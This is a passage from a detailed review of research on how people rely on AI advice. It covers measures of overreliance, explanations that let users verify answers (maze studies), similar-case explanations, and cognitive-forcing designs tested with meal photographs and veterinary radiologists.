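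The researchers took the figure of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, people without highlights also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right, so they mostly stuck to their answer whatever the AI advised. The highlights seem to have helped a little, since people who saw them switched in 39% of the cases where the advice was right and about 31% of those where it was wrong. Seeing this requires comparing the two ratios, because a high score on either may only show that someone rarely switches or nearly always does.

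Other explanations have produced a trade-off more like the dermatologist's. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise. The increase could be from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the decrease from 1.0% to 24.6%.

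### Should the outcome decide?

All of these measures judge a decision by its outcome, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance. They object that nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. A patient who consults the best doctor and gets an unlucky result has not chosen badly. They also object that the definition can classify identical decisions in opposite ways. For example, an AI might predict that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, and the loan officer might agree both times. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer counts as having relied on the AI appropriately once and overrelied once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart.

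They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when a person should expect it to do better than they would, and rejecting it otherwise. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is clearly sensible, even if this turns out to be the rare case in which the AI is wrong. Wang and Talone had a similar idea for automation, but here the expectation can change from case to case.

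What someone should expect depends on what she knows:

- If she knows only the past accuracy of both parties, she should always follow the better one, so the team can equal it but never beat it.
- If she also knows what kind of case she faces, she can do better. Experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there.
- The recommendation itself may be informative. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and check only its all-clears.
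- An explanation may add something more, but Fok and Weld think it rarely does unless it lets her check the answer.

Their last example concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time without help and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but it gives explanations that let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise solve the problem themselves, so their expected accuracies are

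$$\text{Avery: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82 \qquad \text{Blake: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

Avery and Blake both follow the AI whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong, so their reliance is equally good when graded by outcome, but Avery is right far more often. Even Blake's wrong answers count as appropriate reliance as long as they differ from the AI's.

Fok and Weld use this example against outcome-graded reliance, but it works just as well against their alternative, strategy-graded reliance. Avery and Blake both follow the AI exactly when they should expect it to do better, so both also rely on it perfectly by that standard. The example shows that no measure of reliance can replace a measure of performance, because reliance leaves out how well people do on the cases they handle themselves. Fok and Weld accept the general point and recommend overall performance as the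 better way to judge a team.

The objections about luck are stronger, but they matter less when averaging over many cases than when judging a single one. If the loan officer handles thousands of applications, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so a high rate of overreliance shows that she is losing something, though not whether she could have avoided the loss.

To grade reliance by expected performance, researchers need to know not only whether each answer was right, but also what the person would have answered without the AI and how likely the person and the AI each were to be right about that kind of case. They can't estimate those likelihoods from one outcome, so they need many similar cases. They must also decide what the person could reasonably have known, including whether anyone had told her how accurate the AI was. If some mistakes are worse than others, as they are with melanoma,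 the researchers must also decide how much weight to give each kind.

### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a study can do this. It starts from an apparent contradiction in earlier research. When a human-AI team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. But researchers who look for the source of the loss often find that people accepted wrong recommendations, which the usual definition calls overreliance.

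Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses the cases in which she follows it. They define her reliance level as the probability that she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one of them. The comparison uses four scores:

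- $R_0$, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever party is better on average.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the score of the rational decision-maker.
- $R_\gamma$ is the best score the rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The difference between $R$ and $R_0$ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo's group express a person's losses as shares of it:

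$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_\gamma}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_\gamma - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the original dermatologist example, the baseline is the classifier's 80% accuracy. If every lesion contains enough information to show whether the dermatologist or the classifier is right, the rational decision-maker misjudges only the eight lesions that both get wrong, so the benchmark is 92% and the possible gain is 12 percentage points.

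| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the classifier | 21 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Her accuracy ($B$) | 81% | 82% |
| Best accuracy at that reliance level ($R_\gamma$) | 91% | 84% |
| Reliance loss | 1/12 | 8/12 |
| Discrimination loss | 10/12 | 2/12 |

The rational decision-maker would follow the classifier in 20 of the 32 disagreements. Without the explanation, the dermatologist follows it in 21, almost the right number, but she often picks the wrong ones. With the explanation, most of her loss comes from following it too often. Her discrimination loss shrinks partly because someone who nearly always follows the AI has few choices left to get wrong. The two situations still call for different remedies. A general warning to trust the classifier less might help when she has the explanation, but it would do almost no good when she doesn't, because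 then she needs help recognising the classifier's mistakes.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law questions from Bansal's experiment, where explanations had made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Participants followed the AI slightly more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They achieved complementary performance, but only a small part of what was possible. The researchers concluded that explanations for such tasks should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than try to adjust their overall trust in it.

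They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. There, even the rational decision-maker would have done only slightly better than by copying the AI, so the participants had almost no chance of achieving complementary performance. Researchers can make this calculation from people's unaided answers and the AI's answers before they test any explanations.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. No two reviews or law questions are the same, so researchers cannot observe how often each party is right about a given one. The main analysis by Guo's group assumes the rational decision-maker can predict every result in the data, which makes the benchmark too high. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore come from mistakes that nobody could have avoided. As a check, the researchers grouped similar cases and estimated the probabilities within each group, which makes the benchmark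 too low, and they report that their conclusions held. The rational decision-maker also has to choose between the two answers on offer, so the benchmark does not account for a person who sees that both are wrong and finds a third.

### How studies measure reliance now

Most experiments still measure reliance by outcome. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research published since 2018 and found 22 studies that met their criteria. Ten checked whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer's group, which became available only in 2023. The other two measured whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful, an approach Cabitza and colleagues introduced the same year.

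Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers pay more attention to people accepting bad advice than to people ignoring good advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The field probably measures reliance less carefully than these studies do, because the review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

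Even studies that report the same measure may not be comparable, because different definitions can give different rates for the same decisions. Without the explanation, our dermatologist's final answer matched the classifier's in 14 of the 20 cases that the classifier got wrong, an overreliance rate of 70%. Leaving out the eight cases in which she had already made the same mistake gives six out of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct answers a person abandons for wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives six out of 32, or 19%.

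Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before they saw the advice, at least in some conditions, as both ratios require. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that in many real settings, people see the AI's recommendation straight away and never form an independent judgement. They add that asking for a first answer may change the second, because people tend to stick to what they have already said. Their method therefore needs only the AI's accuracy, the share of recommendations people accept and the accuracy of the final decisions. For tasks with two possible answers, these three numbers are enough to work out how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, but not whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

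## The view that explanations help when they make checking easy

A beer review takes seconds to read, so someone checking an AI's verdict on it saves almost no effort by looking at highlighted words instead. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this is why explanations failed in many earlier experiments. When checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people tend to do the task themselves or accept the advice unchecked. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so explanations that make checking easier should reduce it.

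Vasconcelos's group describe this weighing in words, but a little algebra makes it more precise. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share $q$ of cases, a right answer is worth $v$ more than a wrong one, and solving a case unaided takes effort worth $s$. Without an explanation, the only way to check the AI's answer is to solve the case, which pays if $qv > s$. Now suppose an explanation reveals any mistake for an effort of $c$, so that people only have to solve the cases where the AI turns out to be wrong. Checking then pays if

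$$q\,v > c + q\,s$$

The explanation saves effort only if $c < (1-q)\,s$, where $c$ is the effort of checking the AI's answer, $s$ is the effort of solving the case without the AI, and $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking has to take less than 80% of the effort of solving. Checking a verdict on a short review with highlights probably takes more than that, but checking a route drawn on a large maze takes far less.

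### Five studies with mazes

The researchers tested their idea on 731 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

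The first study varied maze difficulty. Some of its 340 participants worked on small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, and others on large ones (50 by 50). Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw the path. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes. On large mazes, the path reduced overreliance and made people's final answers more accurate.

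A later study with 114 new participants found the benefit on large mazes again. It is less certain that difficulty explains why the path seemed to help only on those mazes, because the estimates for small and medium mazes were too imprecise to rule out an equal benefit.

The second study supports the view better. Another 170 people received the same kind of path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people with no explanation. The directions gave the whole route, so the problem was apparently the effort of following them.

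In a small exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes on large mazes even easier to see. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice they can plainly see is wrong, but the design isn't realistic, because a system that could detect its own path crossing a wall wouldn't suggest that exit.

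The 114 participants in the fourth study earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the reward was higher. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching every mistake adds an average of ten cents per maze at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one, and few people would trace a path through a large maze for so little.

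The last study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer for doing it with an explanation. The offer with an explanation started at 50 credits, fell to 25 if they accepted or rose to 75 if they refused, and kept adjusting over five choices. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were small (100 credits were worth ten cents at most), but people gave up more for the explanations that saved them more work.

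### Why a path is a good explanation

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that their highlighted paths were unusually good explanations. A path contains every step needed to reach the exit, whereas a heatmap on a photograph only shows which areas influenced the classifier. Fok and Weld build a general theory on this difference. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To achieve complementary performance, a team must accept the AI's right answers and catch its wrong ones.
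2. An explanation helps with this only so far as it lets the person verify the answer, meaning that she can establish whether it is correct without solving the whole problem.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and a perfectly accurate description of that process can accompany a wrong answer.
4. Most explanations therefore fail to produce complementary performance.

They add that many tasks do not allow easy verification with any explanation, so better methods of explaining would not always help.

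The main example for this view is a maze in which a person must decide whether any route leads to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", she has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line and needs to search only if the line is invalid. Together they can then do better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance, even if the AI is less accurate than she is. She loses little by checking its mistakes and gains whenever it finds a route she would have missed.

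Fok and Weld compare the route through a maze to a certificate, which in computer science is information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. For example, the task might be to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 30 points has about 200 trillion possible colourings, and with every known method, the time needed to find a suitable one can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call the hardest problems whose answers can be checked quickly NP-complete. Solving a maze is not one of them, since a computer can solve even a large maze quickly, but for a person, following a route is still much easier than finding one.

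The same kind of explanation, such as a highlighted passage, can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the encyclopedia doesn't need to check anything else. But suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, when the review goes on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find out whether the label is right, as with the beer review that opened warmly and ended badly.

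Research on human groups gives the theory some independent support. Psychologists have found that a group may need only one member with the right answer to solve a mathematical puzzle, provided that this person can demonstrate it to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who found it needs the ability, time and motivation to show them. Answers to questions of judgement or taste can't be demonstrated in this way. Fok and Weld think that predicting whether someone will commit another crime or repay a loan is closer to these questions than to a mathematical puzzle.

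### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld then sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers and whether people working with the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation enabled verification | Complementary performance | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but explanations may not have contributed | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

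The 21 failures include the hotel reviews, income predictions and apartment prices from earlier sections. Two of the three ambiguous results come from Bansal's experiment, where people did just as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. The five successes involved trivia questions, factual questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

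No explanation that enabled verification failed, which is an unusually clean result. But Fok and Weld do not give rules for deciding which explanations enable verification, or report that anyone classified them without knowing the experiments' results. Some of their classifications are debatable. They count written explanations for multiple-choice questions about long documents as not enabling verification, but interactive explanations for a similar task as enabling it. Interaction may well make answers easier to check, but someone who did not know the results might have put both in the same group. They also count the arguments for the law questions as not enabling verification, although a sound argument can sometimes settle a question of logic.

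The maze studies count as one success, but their results varied by condition. The highlighted path let people check the answer on mazes of every size, yet it clearly helped only on large ones. People could also use the written directions to find a mistake, but the directions did not help at all. The studies also had no group that solved the test mazes without the AI, so they could not directly test complementary performance.

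Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree, so they could reply that written directions make it too much work. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand how much work is too much. Otherwise they can explain any failure by saying that checking was still too difficult. Vasconcelos and colleagues largely avoided this problem by registering most of their predictions before collecting data, including that written directions would lead to more overreliance than a highlighted path.

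The 29 results therefore support the negative half of the theory, that explanations do not help when they do not make checking easy, more strongly than the positive half. Feature importance failed to produce complementary performance on many different tasks, and few people would claim that it lets users verify a prediction about income or crime. The five successes are too few, and the classification too uncertain, to establish that explanations help whenever checking is easy.

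### Where checking runs out

An explanation can also reveal that an AI has made a mistake without revealing the right answer. A heatmap over surgical ink gives the dermatologist good reason to doubt a diagnosis of melanoma. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose such flaws, but give two reasons why this seldom leads to complementary performance. First, the AI's reason for a wrong answer is often plausible, as with the film review. Second, the AI can be right for the wrong reason. The lesion beside the ink may really be a melanoma, and a dermatologist who rejects the diagnosis because of the heatmap will miss it. If she disregards the advice and starts again, she may reach the right diagnosis, but the AI has saved her no time.

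Even in a maze, checking the AI's route may not show whether the exit is reachable. A legal route proves that it is, but if the route is illegal, there may still be another that the AI missed. Whether a route helps also depends on the question. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one of them isn't enough. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help because people could compare the lengths, though they would still have to trust that no shorter paths existed.

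In other tasks, the case doesn't contain the information needed for a check. Whether a borrower repays may depend on an illness or a lost job that comes after the loan, and no explanation of the application can show that. A lesion is already either a melanoma or not when it is photographed, but the photograph may not show which, so a laboratory examines the tissue. An explanation can give the dermatologist better reasons for her decision, but it can't confirm the diagnosis the way a path through a maze confirms the exit.

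### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning they accurately represent how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation is verifiable, meaning people can use it to check the answer. Suppose one program picks the exit of a maze by some obscure method and another draws a path to it. Anyone can follow the path and see that the exit is right, even though the first program didn't choose it that way. People often do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. Conversely, a complete list of the weights in a large linear model is faithful, but nobody could use it to confirm a prediction.

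A defender of faithfulness can answer that it is unnecessary only when the check is conclusive. No explanation can settle whether our lesion is a melanoma, so the dermatologist has to judge how far to trust the classifier on this photograph, and for that she needs to know what it used. If the classifier relied on the ink but an unfaithful heatmap highlights the mole, she won't see the one fact that would have warned her.

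Fok and Weld also grant that faithful explanations can, over time, teach people what an AI does well, and they limit their claim to a single decision considered in isolation. But a dermatologist who uses the same classifier every day is also learning how it behaves. If Fok and Weld are right that most tasks do not allow easy verification, most explanations will have to help in some other way, and their accuracy matters for that.

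### Similar cases as a warning

Checking also depends on what a person already knows. Someone who did not know that a path may not cross a wall could not use the highlighted line. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue on theoretical grounds that this holds generally. They distinguish between understanding what the right answer is, what the model will answer, and when the model is wrong. Unless a person has some relevant intuition of her own, they argue, explanations can improve only her understanding of what the model will answer. This fits the apartment experiments, in which seeing the model's weights made people better at predicting its prices but not at correcting them.

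In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a separate group, Chen, Liao and colleagues, studied how people use such intuitions. They asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud as they worked with an AI. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with the AI's advice. Eight of the cases came with feature importance from LIME, and the other eight came with two similar cases from the AI's training data. For each similar case, participants saw both the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was right on ten of them.

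| Accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with AI and feature importance | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people saw similar cases, they and the AI together did better than either alone on both tasks. They could not have achieved this by copying the true answer from the most similar case, which would have made them right only 60% to 63% of the time. Feature importance explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

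The researchers used the recordings to identify three ways in which people came to override the AI. Some had a strong opinion of their own, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with how the AI had used a particular fact, such as someone's age. The third reason was evidence that the AI was unreliable on cases like the current one, and here the similar cases helped most. When the AI was wrong about the current case, people gave the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both.

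This result is hard to fit into Fok and Weld's theory. Two similar people with high incomes do not prove that a third has one, so the explanation does not verify the answer. People could use the examples to tell when to be suspicious, and some also learned from them which details mattered. Fok and Weld cite the study as evidence that explanations can work by exposing an AI's errors, but they do not include it among their 29 results, where it would have been an example of complementary performance without verification.

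The study is also evidence against the idea that people overrely because they do not pay attention. Its participants were describing their thoughts to a researcher, which probably made them more careful than usual, yet feature importance still led them to accept wrong advice. In ten cases, a participant guessed a profession correctly alone, then switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing the highlighted words. In four of these, the participant disagreed with the explanation but still followed the AI. Some participants said the highlights made them scan the coloured words instead of reading the biography. More effort might not have helped, because the highlights gave them little to check.

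With only 13 people on each task, though, the estimates of these gains are imprecise. People also had the AI's help only when they saw each case for the second time, so practice may explain part of their improvement over working alone. More importantly, nobody received the AI's advice without an explanation or with just a confidence score. An AI that has misjudged two similar cases is probably less reliable on the new one, and a low confidence score might have warned people of this with less reading. When people had first been wrong and the AI was right, they also corrected themselves less often with similar cases than with feature importance (58% against 72% for professions, with a smaller difference for incomes).

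### Showing where the advice came from

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested another way to help people judge advice. A language model assessed each asking price three times, once from the car's photographs, once from its written specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. The researchers expected this to help people catch mistakes, since they might look more closely when the photograph and specification assessments conflicted.

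Compared with people who saw only the combined assessment, people who saw the separate assessments accepted more of the AI's correct recommendations (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode fewer of its wrong ones (35.8% against 41.9%). The whole effect came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, where seeing the agreement reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

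The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no reason for confidence in this experiment. Participants did not know this and received no feedback that could have taught them it. Outside the laboratory, agreement may well be a sign that an AI is right, and people would then be sensible to consider it. But both assessments came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake in both.

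Mishra and colleagues connect their result to Fok and Weld's theory. The separate assessments told people more about how the AI had reached its recommendation, but gave them no further evidence about the car. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such information makes advice more persuasive without making mistakes easier to find. It does not test whether checkable evidence, such as recent sale prices for similar cars, would have worked better.

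## The view that people must be prompted to think before accepting advice

A highlighted path makes a maze easy to check, but only for someone who looks at it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often go by their general impression of the system instead of looking. An explanation may even improve that impression, because people can take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent.

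If Buçinca's group are right, making explanations easier to check may not be enough. A dermatologist who has stopped reading heatmaps won't benefit from a better one, so something has to make her stop and think before she agrees. Designs that prompt this thinking at the moment of decision use what is called cognitive forcing.

### A remedy from medicine

Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they needed, but a bias misleads them or they put the facts together badly. Hospitals and medical schools have tried two kinds of remedy. One is to teach doctors about common biases, in lectures or simulations, and rely on them to remember the lesson later. The other is to intervene while the doctor is deciding, which the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described in 2003 as a cognitive forcing strategy. The doctor may have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" to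 reconsider, or explicitly rule out an alternative. According to the studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite, these strategies improve diagnoses more than teaching does.

These techniques mostly protect a doctor from relying too much on her own first idea. With an AI system, she can also rely too much on its advice, and a design that reduces one of these risks may increase the other. If a dermatologist must commit to "mole" before she sees the classifier's answer, she is less likely to copy a wrong "melanoma", but she may also defend her own answer when the classifier is right.

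### Three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on Mechanical Turk. They recruited 260 people and analysed the answers of 199, after excluding 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs outside the main comparison. For each question, participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so a random guess would find the ingredient about one time in ten and get both choices right about one time in 100.

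A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. It suggested four replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was to the original (the number of flavour molecules that the two foods share, divided by the number found in either). When the AI was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that was already low in them. Participants could notice this because the screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. They had reason to doubt the suggestion if, for example, the list left out rice that was visible on the plate.

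Some participants worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was low. The forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it:

- **On request:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
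- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI got three of each 12 wrong. The table shows how often people were right. The row for questions the AI got right is calculated from the other figures and is approximate, because the published averages are statistically adjusted for differences between participants.

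| Correct answers | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Full decision, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Full decision, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary explanations accepted its choice 64% of the time, and people with forcing designs 48%. In both groups, participants made their own mistakes on roughly another quarter of the answers. Forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People who had never seen the AI got 49% right on the same meals, so even with forcing, bad advice reduced correct answers by nearly half.

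The results for the full decision are weaker. People accepted the AI's whole suggestion in 30% of its wrong cases with ordinary explanations and in 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forcing significantly increased the share of correct answers, but only to 9%. Part of the reason is that participants who rejected the AI's ingredient still had to find the best replacement for a different ingredient, and the AI's four suggestions didn't help with that.

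Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all cases, apparently because losses where the AI was right offset most of the gains where it was wrong (see the calculated row). On finding the ingredient, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong, which added nearly five points to overall accuracy. It seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points in the three quarters where the AI was right, which took away nearly four. Both groups' overall accuracy also remained well below the AI's 75%.

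Still, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 16 points, while the apparent loss on right advice was about five. In the terms Guo's group uses, people seem to have become better at choosing when to follow the AI, rather than just following it less often. This would be worthwhile even at the same average accuracy if the mistakes people make when the AI is wrong were especially harmful, as a missed melanoma is.

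The experiment does not show that people studied the explanations more closely, which was the purpose of forcing them to think. None of the reported designs paired forcing with a recommendation that had no explanation. People may have looked more closely at the meal instead. In the button design, some of the benefit may also have come from participants who never pressed the button and so had no wrong suggestion to copy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer any one of these possible causes. All three designs also still lead up to a recommendation, which Miller objects to.

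### Who liked the designs, and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that made them think. After each set of questions, participants rated the system from 1 to 5. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants who found the task difficult tended to be better at finding the right ingredient in those cases. The researchers concluded that there is a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how effective it is.

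The averages support this less clearly. Trust was 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and preference was 3.78 with explanations and 3.62 with forcing, but neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but rated the task as equally difficult with both.

The correlation may have more to do with the participants than with the designs. Someone who trusts the AI more will accept more of its mistakes, whichever design they use. The people who liked a system best were also worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right, which overreliance doesn't easily explain. Perhaps people who struggled with the task were more grateful for help.

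The researchers also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. Across all cases, the higher-scoring half got the full decision right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the other half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the higher-scoring half's rate from 2% to 11%, a significant gain. The other half's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers warned that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

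This conclusion depends heavily on which result one looks at. Both halves gained significantly and by similar amounts at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for the rest. The published tests also treat each half separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

With ordinary explanations, people who enjoy thinking accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that overreliance comes from not wanting to think. But the others also made far more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%), so they may have accepted fewer wrong ingredients because they paid less attention to both the meal and the AI's suggestion, not because they caught its mistakes.

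People high in need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the other half rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggested that people who don't enjoy thinking might accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, and that a system could use forcing only where it matters most.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

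Researchers have further studied the design in which people decide first, partly because it is easy to build into an existing job. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using AI to help read X-rays. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a probability for every finding and marked it with a red triangle if the probability was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording a full set of provisional answers, which they could then revise.

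The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image. They deliberately included many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

Seeing the advice from the start made radiologists follow it more. When the AI marked a finding, they reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first. The clearest evidence comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. Findings with probabilities of 59% and 61% hardly differ, but only the second gets a triangle, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' answers at that point is probably due to the triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the advice immediately and 11 points for those who decided first.

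As in the meal experiment, those who decided first were also better at resisting wrong advice. On the findings with the most reliable labels, they were right in 66% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. But when the AI was right, they were right slightly less often (94% against 96%).

They achieved this mostly by disregarding the AI. The eight radiologists recorded 10,560 provisional answers and changed 70, so the AI's advice could have changed their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Even when the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answers only about 5% of the time. The meal experiment gave some sign that forcing helped people choose when to follow the AI, but these radiologists rarely followed it.

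It is hard to tell from overall accuracy whether the radiologists should have followed the AI more. The AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its advice immediately and 90% for those who decided first. But only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The separate error rates are more useful. The AI raised fewer false alarms than either group (6% of absent findings, against 8% and 9%) but missed slightly more of the findings that were present (18%, against 16% and 17%). The radiologists might have used the AI to remove some false alarms, but those who decided first rarely did.

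Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a question one has just settled takes effort, and that people look for reasons to keep an answer they have already given. The medical techniques were meant to guard against this risk. The researchers had also expected deciding first to take longer, but both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

The group that saw the advice immediately seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a warning. When these radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not marked, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%. These estimates are rough because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, an early disagreement with the AI may be useful even if the radiologist does not change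 their mind.

The groups had only 11 and eight people, so all of these differences are uncertain. The researchers also used a weaker standard of evidence than usual, counting a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. The radiologists knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. They had no patient history and only one image per animal, so their own judgement was probably less reliable than it is at work.

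Schoeffer's group worried that asking people to answer before they see advice changes their final answer, and the study gives this some support. If it does, most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review include a mild form of cognitive forcing, and may understate how often people accept wrong advice when they see it before answering.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

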